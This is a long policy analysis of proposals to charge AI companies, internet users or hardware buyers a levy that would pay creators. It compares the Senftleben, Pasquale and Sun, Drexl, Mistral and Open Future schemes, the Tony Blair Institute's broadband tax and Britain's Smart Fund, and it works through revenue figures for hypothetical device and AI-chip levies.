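Martin Senftleben, a law professor in Amsterdam, proposed an AI levy in *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (2023) and developed it in *Win-Win* (2025). Pasquale and Sun published their own proposal in 2024. Josef Drexl, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, outlined a third in a talk, *KI-Nutzung und Kreative* (2025), and later in a discussion paper. In March 2026 Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI developer Mistral, called for a levy on AI companies in a *Financial Times* article, *AI companies should pay a content levy in Europe*. The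 think tank Open Future followed in November with *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026).

| Proposal | Base and rate | Ground for the charge | Recipients | What AI companies get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senftleben | Revenue, outputs or prompts; no rate | AI output can replace human work | Authors, largely through collecting societies' social and cultural funds | Freedom to train without opt-outs |
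| Pasquale and Sun | Several options; 5 percent of revenue as an example | Unlicensed use of works in training | Owners of the works used | Use of works whose owners do not object; discounts for licences |
| Drexl | Revenue of AI providers and operators; no rate | A fair share of the gains from AI | Authors only, whether or not AI companies used their works | A copyright exception for training |
| Mensch | European revenue; 1 to 1.5 percent | Use of content that is public online | A European fund for new work and culture | Protection from liability for training |
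| Open Future | EU revenue from access to models; no rate | Training on public content | Creators, rightsholders, libraries, museums and public media | Training without individual opt-outs |

### Charging for competition

Copyright stops people from copying a work but not from competing with it. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA against OpenAI because users could get song lyrics out of its model. The Max Planck Society's *How journalism can survive in the age of AI*, which summarises Drexl's proposal, points out that such copying is fairly rare and that developers try to prevent it. Copyright does not compensate journalists who lose commissions to AI output that copies no one's work.

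Senftleben modelled his levy on an EU rule under which broadcasters pay performers and record producers for playing their records but do not need their permission. The provider of a generative AI system would owe a payment if the system's output has the "potential to serve as a substitute" for human work. To decide this, officials could ask whether the output would be original enough for copyright if a person had made it. The levy would cover image generators but not programs that sort invoices. Officials would assess each system once rather than every output, and an illustrator would not have to prove that she had lost a commission to a machine.

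This test excludes very little, because copyright in the EU requires only free and creative choices, and much of what a general-purpose chatbot writes would qualify if a person had written it. The levy would therefore also apply to a chatbot that people use mainly for office letters.

The harder problem is legal, because it is unclear what an AI company would be paying for when its system's output contains only ideas and styles, which copyright leaves free for everyone. One of Senftleben's two answers is the *domaine public payant*, or paying public domain, under which companies that profit from works whose copyright has expired pay into a fund for living authors. The legal scholar Adolf Dietz argued in 1990 that this money should belong to the "community of authors". The German government had planned to include such a right in the 1965 Copyright Act, which introduced the levy on tape recorders,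 but Parliament left it out. Senftleben argues that if authors as a group can have a claim on Beethoven's symphonies, they can also have one on unprotected styles that a machine learned from human work.

Senftleben's other answer treats the levy as a late payment for training. The Court of Justice allowed Spain to charge the seller of an MP3 player before anyone had copied a song onto it. He reasons that a legislature can also charge an AI company after the copying, when it begins to sell the finished system. A developer would owe nothing on a model that never reached the market, and foreign and domestic companies would owe the same on what they sell in a country.

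Whether a company that has licensed every work in its training data should owe the levy depends on the levy's purpose. If the levy is a late payment for training, the company has already paid, but if it compensates for competition, the company owes as much as any other, because its images replace an illustrator's just as well. Senftleben calls the obligation "inescapable", which fits compensation for competition better.

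The law professor Christophe Geiger, reviewing the 2023 article for Jotwell, sympathised with the aim but expected people who defend a free public domain to resist a paid one. He suggested an idea he had proposed with Vincenzo Iaia, a copyright exception that would allow training in return for payment. Their proposal has a more conventional legal basis than Senftleben's levy, because training involves copying protected works. But developers could avoid paying by training in another country. The levy would avoid this problem and spare developers the work of checking opt-outs and listing what they trained on.

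Drexl would not tie payment to training at all. He calls the payment benefit sharing, not remuneration for the use of a work. According to heise online's *Legal scholars*, creators whose works no AI company has used would also get money, because they face the same competition. Nobody would have to prove which works a model was trained on. The EU would have to change its rules on collecting societies, which generally require them to pay out according to use.

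This charge is simple to run but harder to justify, since photographers never had to compensate the portrait painters they put out of work. Drexl replies that AI still depends on the people it displaces, because models trained too heavily on machine-made text make more errors and may eventually collapse. That gives AI companies their own reason to keep authors in business. Drexl also argues that democracy needs journalists, which is a reason for public support of journalism from any source. For that purpose, Drexl proposes a separate charge on households, modelled on the German broadcasting fee. Voters would decide each year which publishers received the money, much as in Baker's voucher plan, and publishers would qualify only if journalists' pay made up a minimum share of their costs.

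Other scholars have concluded that a separate payment is needed to supplement copyright. The Berlin law professor de la Durantaye recommends a levy based on AI companies' revenue, arguing that generative AI replaces human work mostly through acts that copyright does not cover. Till Kreutzer, in the *GenKI Position Paper on Remuneration*, argues that neither bans nor existing copyright law can correct the imbalance between AI and the creative work it relies on. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, by the economist Christian Koboldt, proposes a levy based on capability and draws on research into how far language models memorise their training data.

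### Charging for the works used in training

Pasquale and Sun keep their levy tied to training. They base it on unjust enrichment, the legal principle that people should not keep a benefit they gained unfairly at someone else's expense. The levy would therefore apply only to works that a company has used without a licence. A company that licensed all the works it used would owe nothing, and one that licensed a significant part of them would get a matching discount. Universities and very small providers would pay little or nothing.

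Owners who dislike the levy could opt out. Once they had documented an infringement, the AI company would have to remove their works from its databases, and they could then ask for a better deal or refuse altogether. This gives owners some bargaining power, but removing a book from a database does not change a model already trained on it. Pasquale and Sun also consider whether so many owners would opt out that models would get worse. They note that people seldom use opt-outs in other fields, and cite researchers who trained an image model on about 70 million pictures, 3 percent of the usual number, without losing quality.

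Mensch wants to end most of this bargaining. He complains that the EU's opt-out system is unworkable and puts European developers at a disadvantage to American and Chinese ones, which train at home under looser rules. His levy would apply to every company that sells AI models in Europe, wherever it is based. In return, ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* reports, developers could train on anything accessible online without risking a lawsuit. They would still negotiate licences for other uses.

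Reports of the rate differ. Mistral's head of external affairs, Audrey Herblin-Stoop, told AFP that the company had in mind 1.0 to 1.5 percent of revenue. Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* (2026) mentions a report of 1 to 5 percent that Mistral had not confirmed, and Electron Libre gives 3 to 5 percent. Herblin-Stoop's figure is the most reliable because it comes from the company. According to Electron Libre, the French songwriters' society SACEM cautiously welcomed the idea, while producers preferred voluntary licences. Electron Libre compares the plan to a fund that Google set up in 2013 under pressure from rightsholders. Mistral has an interest in the plan, since it would get the same legal protection as its American rivals while paying only on its own sales.

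Open Future turned Mensch's idea into a fuller scheme after consulting Mistral, the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs and others. A company would owe the levy when it sold access in the EU to a model trained on public content. Owners could no longer opt out of training individually, but content behind a paywall would stay outside the scheme, and owners could license it as before. The levy would not affect the market for retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up current articles to answer a question. Research would be exempt, as would releasing open-source models until someone sold access to them.

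Open Future objects to individual licensing mainly because it happens between the largest AI developers and the largest rightsholders. An independent photographer has no one at OpenAI to negotiate with, and a small developer cannot afford to negotiate with every publisher. A collective payment would include both. The drawback is that a photographer who does not want AI developers to use her pictures would have to put them behind a paywall, where fewer customers would see them.

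### What the rates would raise

A company would owe very different amounts under the rates that people have suggested. According to Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright*, Axel Voss, the German member who drafted the European Parliament's report on copyright and AI, first wanted an interim fee of 5 to 7 percent of global revenue. At that rate, a company with €10 billion in yearly revenue would owe €500 million to €700 million, even if only €2 billion of its revenue came from the EU.

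| Rate | Charged on | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 1 to 1.5 percent | €2 billion | €20 million to €30 million |
| Pasquale and Sun's example, 5 percent | €10 billion | €500 million |
| Voss's interim fee, 5 to 7 percent | €10 billion | €500 million to €700 million |

At Mistral's rate, AI companies would need European revenue of €67 billion to €100 billion a year for the levy to raise as much as private copying levies do worldwide. On €20 billion in revenue, the levy would raise €200 million to €300 million, roughly what France alone collected from device levies in 2021.

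Pasquale and Sun also consider basing the levy on what AI companies spend. These companies need skilled staff, computing equipment and training data, and pay heavily for the first two. If legislators decided that the data was worth as much as either, a company that spent €3 billion on staff and €3 billion on equipment would owe €3 billion for data. Pasquale and Sun accept that this might be excessive and that a smaller share could be enough.

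Many people use AI for free, and a levy set as a percentage of revenue would collect nothing from a free service without advertising. Senftleben expects his levy to make free AI tools impossible unless the provider pays the levy itself, but that would be true of a charge per prompt or per image, not of a percentage of revenue. A similar problem arises when a company builds its model into a search engine or word processor at no extra charge. Open Future would treat such a company as if it had sold access to the model, but has not settled how to measure the amount.

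### Would the payments be too small to matter?

The American law professor Pamela Samuelson doubts that any collective scheme would help creators much. AI companies train on billions of works, so each owner would get very little, and administration would use up much of the money. Pasquale and Sun respond with the example of Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 e-books that several companies have used for training. A single payment of $5 million would come to at least $25 per book, and Microsoft could have paid $50 million, or $250 per book, with less than a thousandth of its 2023 profit.

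Their example works because Books3 is small. LAION, a collection for training image models, lists about 5 billion pictures.

| Money to share | Works | Payment per work |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 200,000 books | $25 |
| $50 million | 200,000 books | $250 |
| $50 million | 5 billion images | 1 cent |
| $500 million | 5 billion images | 10 cents |

A photographer with 1,000 pictures in the collection would get $10 from the $50 million and $100 from the $500 million. In practice, writers, musicians and photographers would have to share one levy, so the payment per book would also be lower than in the example. But many companies would pay, perhaps every year, and the total would grow with their revenue. Samuelson's objection therefore applies much more to pictures and web pages than to books.

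Senftleben replies that his levy was never supposed to pay for each work. Collecting societies would divide the money among types of work and add it to payments they already make, at little extra cost. They could take account of what users ask for, paying crime writers more if many prompts asked for crime stories. Much of the money could go to projects and grants, which the Court of Justice has allowed for private copying levies. He thus deals with the cost of administration, but largely concedes that most individuals would get little.

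Pasquale and Sun also make an argument that does not depend on the size of the payments. Even if there were no fair way to divide the money, they say, a levy would take away part of what AI companies gained from using works without consent, and so reduce their power. That may be a good reason to penalize the companies, but a penalty would not help a songwriter who has lost commissions.

Samuelson also fears that levies in many countries would together make AI too expensive to develop. A levy on revenue largely avoids this. Even if every country charged 1.5 percent of what a company earned there, the company would pay only 1.5 percent of its total revenue.

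### Would the money reach creators?

The proposals differ most in how they treat creators who have sold their copyrights. Pasquale and Sun would pay the current copyright owners. They argue that creators benefit indirectly, since a publisher will pay more for a copyright that brings in levy money. That benefit depends on the author's bargaining power, and authors who sold their rights before the levy existed would not receive it.

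Drexl would pay only authors and forbid them to transfer their right to payment. He argues that publishers increasingly use AI themselves, in ways that harm their authors, and that licensing deals do not guarantee authors a fair share. Open Future would let rightsholders share in the money but reserve part of it for authors and performers, who could not sign that part away. French performers' fixed share of the private copying levy shows that such rules can work. Neither rule could stop a publisher from offering a smaller advance to an author who also expects levy money.

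Mensch's fund would finance new productions and cultural institutions. It would not pay individual creators for their work, although ITPro notes that most of them consider such payment crucial. A screenwriter could benefit if the fund supported a film she worked on, but a novelist whose books helped to train a model would have no claim to payment. Creative Commons, which publishes the free licences of the same name, also prefers a fund. In *Key Issues* (2026), a list of priorities for the European Commission, it supports a levy for the "open information ecosystem" but no individual right to payment. Open Future's scheme would set aside a fixed share for libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters. Developers use these institutions' collections, but the institutions often own no copyright in them.

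Drexl suggests dividing the money by proportionally increasing what collecting societies already pay an author, for instance during the five years after a work appears. A successful songwriter would get a large increase, while someone who writes advertising copy for a fee may get nothing, because no society pays her royalties. Yet she may be more exposed to AI than the songwriter. Drexl would let the societies spend part of the levy on training for authors, which could help people like her if the societies admitted them.

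### A charge on internet connections

In April 2025 the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, proposed charging internet users instead, through a small tax on broadband and mobile subscriptions. The institute supported a British government plan to let AI developers train on publicly available works unless the owner opted out, and the tax was meant to ease the change for artists. It was a far more modest version of the technology tax that Fisher proposed in 2004.

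The Institute assumed 116.1 million mobile subscriptions at £20 a month and 28.5 million broadband subscriptions at £50.

| | Subscriptions | Yearly spending | Tax at 0.1 percent | Tax at 0.44 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile | 116.1 million | £27.9 billion | £27.9 million | £122.6 million |
| Broadband | 28.5 million | £17.1 billion | £17.1 million | £75.2 million |
| Total | 144.6 million | £45.0 billion | £45.0 million | £197.8 million |

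At the higher rate, someone with one subscription of each kind would pay 31 pence a month, or about £3.70 a year. The mobile figure includes connections for machines such as smart meters, which probably cost much less than £20 a month. If 30 million of the mobile subscriptions were for machines and cost £2 a month, the tax would raise about £169 million instead of £198 million.

The money would first pay for a new Centre for AI and Creative Industries, which would train artists and develop AI tools for them. The Institute writes that this would leave "hundreds of millions of pounds" for other uses, which is impossible in any one year if the tax raises only £200 million. The Institute would give most of the rest to collecting societies, since they have more experience of paying artists than the government does.

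The Institute accepted that a levy on AI companies would reach those who profit directly, but argued that even a levy of less than 1 percent might scare off investors because of the attention it would get. It added that legislators would have trouble defining AI, and that Britain could expect pressure from Washington because American companies dominate the industry. A connection tax needs no cooperation from abroad, a small number of providers could collect it, and people could not avoid it by ordering from other countries, as they can with a levy on devices.

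The payment also had a legal purpose. The Institute feared that a training exception without compensation might fail the three-step test, and that rightsholders would challenge it as they had challenged Britain's private copying exception. A tax on households could reduce that risk only if the courts accepted that it compensated the right people, and spending most of the money on a new centre would make that harder to argue.

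Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who left an AI company because it supported training on unlicensed music, objected that households would pay instead of the companies. The Institute had expected this criticism and argued that companies develop AI because consumers want it, so it is reasonable to ask them to support artists. It added that people with slightly less money to spend would also spend slightly less on AI.

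Newton-Rex's argument is stronger. AI companies would gain the right to train on British works without paying for it, and would lose too little business to notice. The tax would not fall mainly on people who use AI. The Institute admits that no public data links spending on internet access to use of AI, and assumes that households with larger data contracts use more AI. The size of a contract probably depends more on watching films online than on using a chatbot. AI companies might also pass a levy on to consumers, but only to those who pay for AI.

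The Institute would exempt the cheap broadband packages that providers sell to poor households. Without this exemption, the tax would be regressive. The Institute also warned against taxing the general public to support artists, who tend to come from better-off families.

### The law in Europe

The European Parliament asked for new rules on AI and copyright in a report it adopted in March 2026 (Euronews, *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright*, 2026). According to ITPro, it refused to let developers train on everything in exchange for a flat-rate payment, a central feature of the Mistral and Open Future plans, which both appeared later. The Parliament wanted voluntary collective licences for each creative sector, payment for past use and a right for owners to keep their works out of training. It also wanted EU copyright law to cover every generative AI system sold in the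 EU, wherever the developer trained it.

The law firm Osborne Clarke explains that the EU's Intellectual Property Office would keep a register of opt-outs and help the two sides agree on licences. Inside Global Tech describes a further demand that AI companies immediately be required to pay when they reuse press articles in search results and similar services. None of this is binding, because only the European Commission can propose EU laws.

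The vote went against advice the Parliament had published three months earlier. PYMNTS's *EU Parliament Report Endorses Compulsory Copyright Licensing for AI Training* (2025) describes a study that presents a compulsory licence as the most workable way to balance innovation and pay. Under such a licence, copyright owners must allow training but are paid for it. In *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing*, Open Future criticised the Parliament for demanding "full control" for press publishers, arguing that copyright had never given anyone such control.

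The Commission has not chosen between these approaches. On 29 September 2026 it opened a consultation on copyright, with a deadline of 3 November. The consultation covers four subjects, including AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). The Commission is considering "targeted" changes to the law, according to Satellifacts' *Commission européenne / Droit d'auteur : consultation sur l'IA générative* (2026). It has said it wants to improve creators' pay and make it easier for AI developers to use protected works. Open Future argues that individual licences cannot achieve both, since stricter opt-outs reduce access and broader exceptions reduce pay. In July, Drexl urged the Commission in *EU Copyright reform* (2026) to balance authors' and publishers' interests against the need to keep European AI competitive.

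On the day the consultation closed, Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the Court of Justice, gave his view of the existing law. The Hungarian publisher Like Company had sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, which used news articles to answer users. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He discussed them anyway to assist the judges, but warned that some of his views were provisional.

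Szpunar considers training to involve copying protected works, so developers need either permission or an exception. His analysis suggests that the text and data mining exception covers this copying. He concludes that the three-step test gives no reason to read the exception more narrowly, since training neither conflicts with the normal exploitation of works nor unreasonably harms their owners. He is less favourable to Google on retrieval. In his view, a chatbot that fetches a news article to answer a question is using the article online, which can fall under the separate right that EU law gives press publishers.

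An advocate general's opinion does not bind the court. Judgment usually follows some months later, so a ruling is more likely in 2027 than in 2026, and the judges may well leave the question of training for another case. If they agreed with Szpunar on training, developers could train without payment on works whose owners had not opted out, because the exception provides for no compensation. Rightsholders could still use opt-outs to bargain for licences, but a levy would need a new law, and its supporters could not argue that existing copyright law already required the payment. Such a ruling would matter least to Drexl, whose levy does not depend on whether training infringes copyright.

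## How a levy on computers and AI chips would work

Britain's Smart Fund is the closest proposal to a new hardware levy, although its stated purpose is to pay for private copying, not AI. DACS, the collecting society for British visual artists, leads the campaign for it, which began in 2021. Manufacturers or importers would make a single payment on each phone, tablet or computer, usually 1 to 3 percent of its sale value. In *Collective licensing*, DACS estimates that this would raise £255 million to £275 million a year. An independent panel would divide the money among art forms according to what people use, and collecting societies would pay it out.

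### The Smart Fund since 2021

More than 100 people in the arts, including the actors Olivia Colman and Imelda Staunton, supported the plan in a letter to *The Times*. According to an article on the digital newsstand Zinio, they wanted artists to receive money when someone saves a painting as phone wallpaper or illegally streams a film on a laptop. The European levies that the campaign cites as a model do not cover the second example, because they exclude pirated works.

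The campaign also wants to protect income from abroad. European levy systems pay British rightsholders for copies of their works, and the Earl of Clancarty told the House of Lords that Brexit had put this money at risk. Foreign societies have less reason to keep paying if Britain sends nothing back. In April 2024 the Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee called for payment when people copy songs and other works to their devices or move them between devices. It asked the government to introduce, within twelve months, a scheme that would at least safeguard the foreign payments.

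That September, 4,223 artists and arts workers asked the new Labour government for the Smart Fund, according to CISAC's *Over 4,000 artists and arts professionals sign a letter to DCMS*. The columnist Mary Harrington, writing in UnHerd (2024), accused DACS of proposing a tax that it would then hand out itself, and expected most of the money to go to artists who were already well known. DACS could almost double its payments if a British levy raised £200 million and were divided as in France, where still images get 8.5 percent. That share would be £17 million, and DACS distributed £17.6 million in 2023, according to CVAN's *Over 4000 artists and arts workers call on new government to support*. Harrington's expectation about well-known artists matches the pattern at SACEM in France, where a few songwriters receive most of the money.

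Arts Professional's *No current plans for statutory private copying levy* reports that the government told the committee in November 2024 that it had no current plans for a levy but did not rule one out. The arts minister, Chris Bryant, thought streaming "may have led to an overall decline in private copying" and wanted evidence of what people do now. The Smart Fund's design does little to meet this concern, because its levy is a percentage of the sale price and does not depend on how much people copy. If phones became 10 percent more expensive while people copied half as much, manufacturers would pay 10 percent more per phone.

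In January 2025 Lord Bassam proposed a Smart Fund amendment to a bill on data. Parallel Parliament's *Data Use and Access Bill* (2025) records Lord Freyberg, a member of DACS, citing a YouGov survey for the society. It found that 63 percent of people downloaded cultural works for free and 72 percent supported paying artists when people share their work digitally. That support does not show that people would be willing to pay more for a phone. Bassam's side withdrew the amendment, and the bill became law in June without it.

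The campaign turned more directly to AI in October 2026, when the heads of four collecting societies wrote to *The Guardian*. Anthropic had just announced a plan to commit 5 percent of its shares to a public-benefit fund, if its stockholders agreed, and the four argued that creators should share in the value their work helps produce. EconoTimes' *UK Collecting Society Leaders Urge Device Fund as Government Seeks More Evidence* (2026) points out that the Smart Fund's own materials still describe a payment for private copying, not for AI training. It also cites University of Glasgow figures that explain the societies' concern. Self-employed visual artists had a median income of £12,500 a year, 47 percent less in real terms than in 2010, and professional authors earned a median of £7,000 from writing.

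A parliamentary committee supports the Smart Fund, but no minister does, and there is no bill for it. It is also unclear which minister is responsible for AI and copyright. In the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter of 13 October, the committee's chair asked the government who was in charge of it.

Very few people have proposed a levy on hardware because of AI. The French laptop levy and the Smart Fund would both compensate for private copying, and Pasquale and Sun mention a charge per device only to reject it. No one seems to back a levy on AI accelerators to fund creators, so its details have to be invented.

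### Two possible designs

Both designs aim to raise £200 million a year, the amount the Tony Blair Institute wanted from its proposed tax on internet connections. That is about £2.90 per inhabitant, somewhat less than people in Germany and France paid through their levies in 2018.

| | Flat charge on consumer devices | Percentage charge on AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Base | New phones, tablets, laptops and desktops | New AI accelerators installed in British data centres |
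| Payer | Manufacturer or importer | Importer of the chips or servers, with the data centre's operator liable if the importer does not pay |
| Rate | About £13 per device | About 6 to 7 percent of the chip's value |
| Exemptions | Devices under £150, refurbished devices, purchases by businesses and public bodies | Universities, hospitals and public research |
| Imports | Collection together with VAT, including by online marketplaces | Customs declarations checked against a register of data centres |
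| Refunds | Exports, and businesses that bought from an ordinary shop | Chips that leave the country, and computing time rented for science |
| Recipients | Authors and performers, through collecting societies | Half through collecting societies, half as grants to creators whom the societies do not reach |

The rate follows from a simple formula:

rate = revenue target ÷ (taxable sales × share collected)

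The share collected is the part of taxable sales on which someone pays the levy. It is below 100 percent because some sellers evade the levy and some buyers order from abroad.

### Thirteen pounds on a phone

The Smart Fund's own figures leave the size of the British market very uncertain. Its supporters estimate that the levy would raise between £250 million and £300 million a year. Raising £300 million at 1 percent would require taxable sales of £30 billion, while raising £250 million at 3 percent would require only £8.3 billion.

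Suppose that, after all exemptions, British consumers buy 12 million phones and 6 million laptops, desktops and tablets a year, at an average of £500 including VAT. Taxable sales would then be 18 million devices, worth £9 billion. These are round assumptions, not statistics, but French figures make the number of computers plausible. Importers there expected a levy of mostly €24 to €30 per computer to raise €90 million, which suggests sales of roughly 3 million to 4 million computers, excluding tablets.

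| Share collected | Flat charge per device | The same revenue as a percentage of price |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | £11.11 | 2.2 percent |
| 85 percent | £13.07 | 2.6 percent |
| 70 percent | £15.87 | 3.2 percent |
| 50 percent | £22.22 | 4.4 percent |

On these assumptions, the Smart Fund would need a levy of 2.8 to 3.3 percent to raise between £250 million and £300 million, even if nobody avoided it. A rate near 1 percent would be enough only if the levy covered far more than phones and computers.

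The £200 million is also the amount the societies would collect before taking their share. If they kept 10 percent, creators would receive £180 million. For creators to receive the full £200 million, the societies would have to collect £222 million, and the charge would rise to £14.52 if 85 percent of the levy due were collected.

Leakage is worse than the table suggests, because a higher charge gives people more reason to avoid it. If every £1 of the charge drove away 1 percent of sales, the government would have to charge £12.73 to raise £200 million, and 13 percent of sales would be lost. If every £1 drove away 2 percent, the charge would be £16.67 and a third of sales would be lost. At 3 percent, the levy could raise at most £150 million, because beyond a certain point each increase in the charge would lose more revenue than it gained. Such strong avoidance is unlikely for £500 phones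 but not for very cheap devices, which is one reason to exempt cheap devices.

A flat charge is easy to administer because an importer only has to count devices, but it takes a larger share of the price of cheaper ones. On a £150 phone, a £13 charge is nearly 9 percent of the price, while a 2.6 percent charge would be about £4.

Few businesses elsewhere in Europe claim refunds of the levy. Britain could spare businesses from having to make these claims by letting companies deduct the levy on the VAT returns they already file. A company with 40 new laptops would enter the £520 levy in one extra box on its return. Charities and public bodies that do not file full VAT returns would still need a separate way to recover the levy.

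France's levy had about 200,000 recipients in 2020, and the median payment was a little over an eighth of the average. With the same number of recipients and the same ratio of median to average, £180 million would give British creators an average of £900 and a median of about £120. A £120 payment would add less than 2 percent to the income of an author who earns the median £7,000 from writing.

### Seven percent on an AI chip

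A charge on AI accelerator chips would have few payers. A handful of companies design almost all of these chips, factories in Asia make most of them, and they reach Britain in expensive consignments bound for a small number of large data centres. Customs officers could count the chips far more easily than anyone can count prompts or songs.

Deciding which chips the levy should cover is harder. The graphics card in a gaming computer does the same calculations as a data centre chip, only more slowly and with less memory. A performance threshold could separate the two, and the United States has used such thresholds in its export controls since 2022. Chips improve quickly, so the government would have to raise the threshold regularly or the levy would eventually apply to ordinary laptops. CISAC recommends reviewing levies every two to four years, and describes how Japan's levy income collapsed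 because its list of covered devices went out of date.

Accelerators are also hard to value. Most arrive inside servers, and a seller could put a low price on the chips and a high one on the cables and software. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators and install them in their own data centres, so those chips may have no market price. The government would therefore have to publish an official value for each chip model, much as European countries publish tariffs for phones.

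Britain has also promised, under the World Trade Organization's Information Technology Agreement, not to charge customs duties on computers and most chips. The levy would therefore have to apply equally to any chips made in Britain, so that it counted as a domestic tax even when collected at the border.

Suppose that data centre operators buy £4 billion of taxable accelerators a year for use in Britain, although purchases could easily be twice as high in one year and half as high in the next. If the levy were collected in full, the rate would need to be 5 percent. The largest loss of revenue would come from companies that put their chips in another country. The table shows what happens if each percentage point of the levy drives away a given share of purchases.

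| Purchases lost per percentage point | Rate needed for £200 million | Total purchases lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 percent | None |
| 2 percent | 5.6 percent | 11 percent |
| 4 percent | 6.9 percent | 28 percent |
| 5 percent | 10.0 percent | 50 percent |
| 6 percent | No rate is high enough | Not applicable |

In the fourth row, Britain would lose half its new AI computing capacity to raise £200 million for creators. In the last row, the levy could never raise more than £167 million. Nobody knows which row is realistic. Chips are only part of a data centre's cost, and if they were half of it, a 6.9 percent levy would add about 3.5 percent to the total. Cheaper electricity or a faster grid connection elsewhere could easily matter more. But if two sites were otherwise similar, an operator would have a clear reason to choose the one outside Britain.

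The income would also vary a lot from year to year. A new data centre with 20,000 chips at £30,000 each would pay £41 million at 6.9 percent, a fifth of the yearly target. It might then pay nothing until it replaced the chips. A fund could save money from good years, as long as the Treasury did not take it.

Scientists use the same chips to forecast the weather and predict the shapes of proteins. Exempting a university that owns its chips is simple. It is harder when a cloud company rents the same chip to a cancer researcher and an advertising agency, but such companies keep records of the hours they bill. If the levy on a £30,000 chip were 6 percent, or £1,800, and exempt researchers used a tenth of the chip's working hours over its life, the company could claim back £180 and would have to pass it on to the researchers through lower bills. Auditors could check these claims much more easily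 than a private copying society can check what employees do with their laptops.

### Open-weight models and the case for charging hardware

The best argument for a levy on hardware is that people can download open-weight models and run them on their own machines. These users pay no subscription and send no prompts to a company. Levies on AI revenue or prompts would therefore miss them, because there is no revenue and nobody counts the prompts. Buying the machine is the last purchase a government can observe.

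This argument is weaker for the flat charge than it first seems. Suppose that only 1 million of the 18 million devices sold each year ever run a generative model locally. Buyers of the other 17 million would pay 94 percent of the levy, although they either don't use AI or use it through a company that the government could charge directly. Raising the £200 million from only the 1 million devices that run models locally would take £200 per device, and sellers could not identify those devices anyway, because gamers buy the same graphics cards.

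The argument for a hardware levy is stronger for businesses than for hobbyists. An advertising agency that rents accelerators to run an open-weight image model may replace far more paid illustration than a hobbyist does. Because the agency pays for computing time rather than an AI service, a levy on sales of AI services could miss it. Open Future's plan, for example, would charge for an open model only once somebody sold access to it. A levy on data centre chips would reach the agency through its rental bill, whichever model it used and wherever the developer was based.

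The levy would also fall on many uses of computing that don't compete with creators. The Tony Blair Institute expects the generative AI that competes directly with the creative industries to be a small part of the AI economy. If a tenth of computing time went to making text, pictures and music that people might otherwise have bought, nine tenths of the levy would come from other uses, such as writing software, detecting fraud and designing drugs. A charge on sales of image and music generators would be much better targeted, and would mainly miss those who run their own generators.

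### The Blair Institute's two objections

The Tony Blair Institute considered device levies before settling on a levy on internet connections. One of its two reasons for rejecting device levies was that people would buy their devices abroad and try to avoid the levy at the border as well.

Importing phones to avoid the levy would be a modest problem. A £500 phone already includes £83 of VAT, so buyers already have a good reason to import one untaxed, and the levy would raise the possible saving by £13, or about a sixth. British law makes online marketplaces responsible for VAT on many goods from abroad and charges VAT on other imports at the border. The levy could use the same system. Special import rules can reduce revenue more than individual shoppers do. In 2024 Paraguay reduced the levy on devices imported under a scheme for shopping tourists, which halved revenue according to CISAC,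 and it reversed the reduction the following year.

The objection is much more serious for AI chips, although the Institute did not have them in mind. A shopper who buys a phone abroad still has to get it into Britain, but a company can leave its chips in Ireland or Norway and send only the answers, which arrive in a few hundredths of a second. British customers would use the same chatbot, British creators would face the same competition, and the levy would raise nothing. The government could charge for computing that customers buy from abroad, but that would be a charge on a service, much like an AI revenue levy, and the government would no longer need to count chips.

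The Institute's second objection is that devices do not create or profit from generative AI, so it is unclear why their sellers should bear part of the cost. The traditional answer is that sellers pass the levy on to buyers, though the evidence for this is thin. DACS even says that research has found no effect on consumer prices. If that were right, manufacturers or shops would bear the whole cost, and the Institute's objection would be at its strongest.

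But the Institute's own plan has the same weakness, since broadband providers do not create generative AI either. The objection does not apply to a levy on accelerators, because the companies that design these chips have earned more from the AI boom than most model developers, and data centre operators buy the chips in order to sell AI.

The Institute also argues, correctly, that broadband services are easier to define than "smart devices". A levy on computers or AI chips would lead to years of lawsuits over whether it covered watches, games consoles and mid-range graphics cards. Germany took a decade to settle whether its levy covered computers.

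### Charging a machine that copies nothing

The private copying argument requires that the person who pays, or at least someone with a similar device, makes a copy. EU countries may already presume that private buyers copy. A legislature could also presume that every laptop buyer generates pictures, but this would not establish any harm that copyright recognises. An owner who types a prompt usually does not copy anyone's work; the developer did that months earlier, on other machines.

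European levies on devices sometimes charge for activity that happens elsewhere. According to CISAC, the Netherlands adds a surcharge for cloud copying to its levy on phones, tablets and computers. But the device's owner chose to make those cloud copies and owns them, whereas training copies belong to a company that the buyer may never have heard of.

Open-weight models might avoid this problem. Lawyers disagree about whether a model's parameters contain copies of the works it was trained on, and researchers have extracted some works from some models. If the parameters do contain copies, anyone who downloads a model for personal use copies those works too, and a private copying levy might apply. But the private copying exception covers only copies from a lawful source. If the developer trained the model without a licence or a copyright exception, the model may not be a lawful source, and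 if the developer had a licence, it may already have paid for such copies. The argument also applies only to the small minority of people who download models.

The private copying argument fails for data centre chips because companies cannot make private copies. Senftleben's idea of a late payment for training fits better, but an accelerator may be used only to run a model trained in another country, or to train models on data that the chip's owner has licensed.

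That leaves an earmarked tax, whose supporters would have to show only that creators need the money and that hardware is a sensible thing to tax. The second is hard to show, because a tax on AI revenue is more closely tied to the gains from AI and a tax on connections is harder to avoid. A hardware tax makes most sense as a supplement that reaches people who run their own models. A country with both a chip levy and a revenue levy could let AI companies deduct what they paid on chips from what they owe on revenue, so that the chip levy fell mainly on computing that the revenue levy had missed.

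Calling the charge a tax would affect who gets the money. Under the Berne Convention, countries must generally give foreign authors the same copyright protection as their own, while a government may reserve a cultural grant for its own artists. A British tax could therefore send more of the £200 million to British creators. But it would give French and German societies nothing in return for the levy payments they send to Britain, and protecting those payments is one of the main purposes of the Smart Fund.

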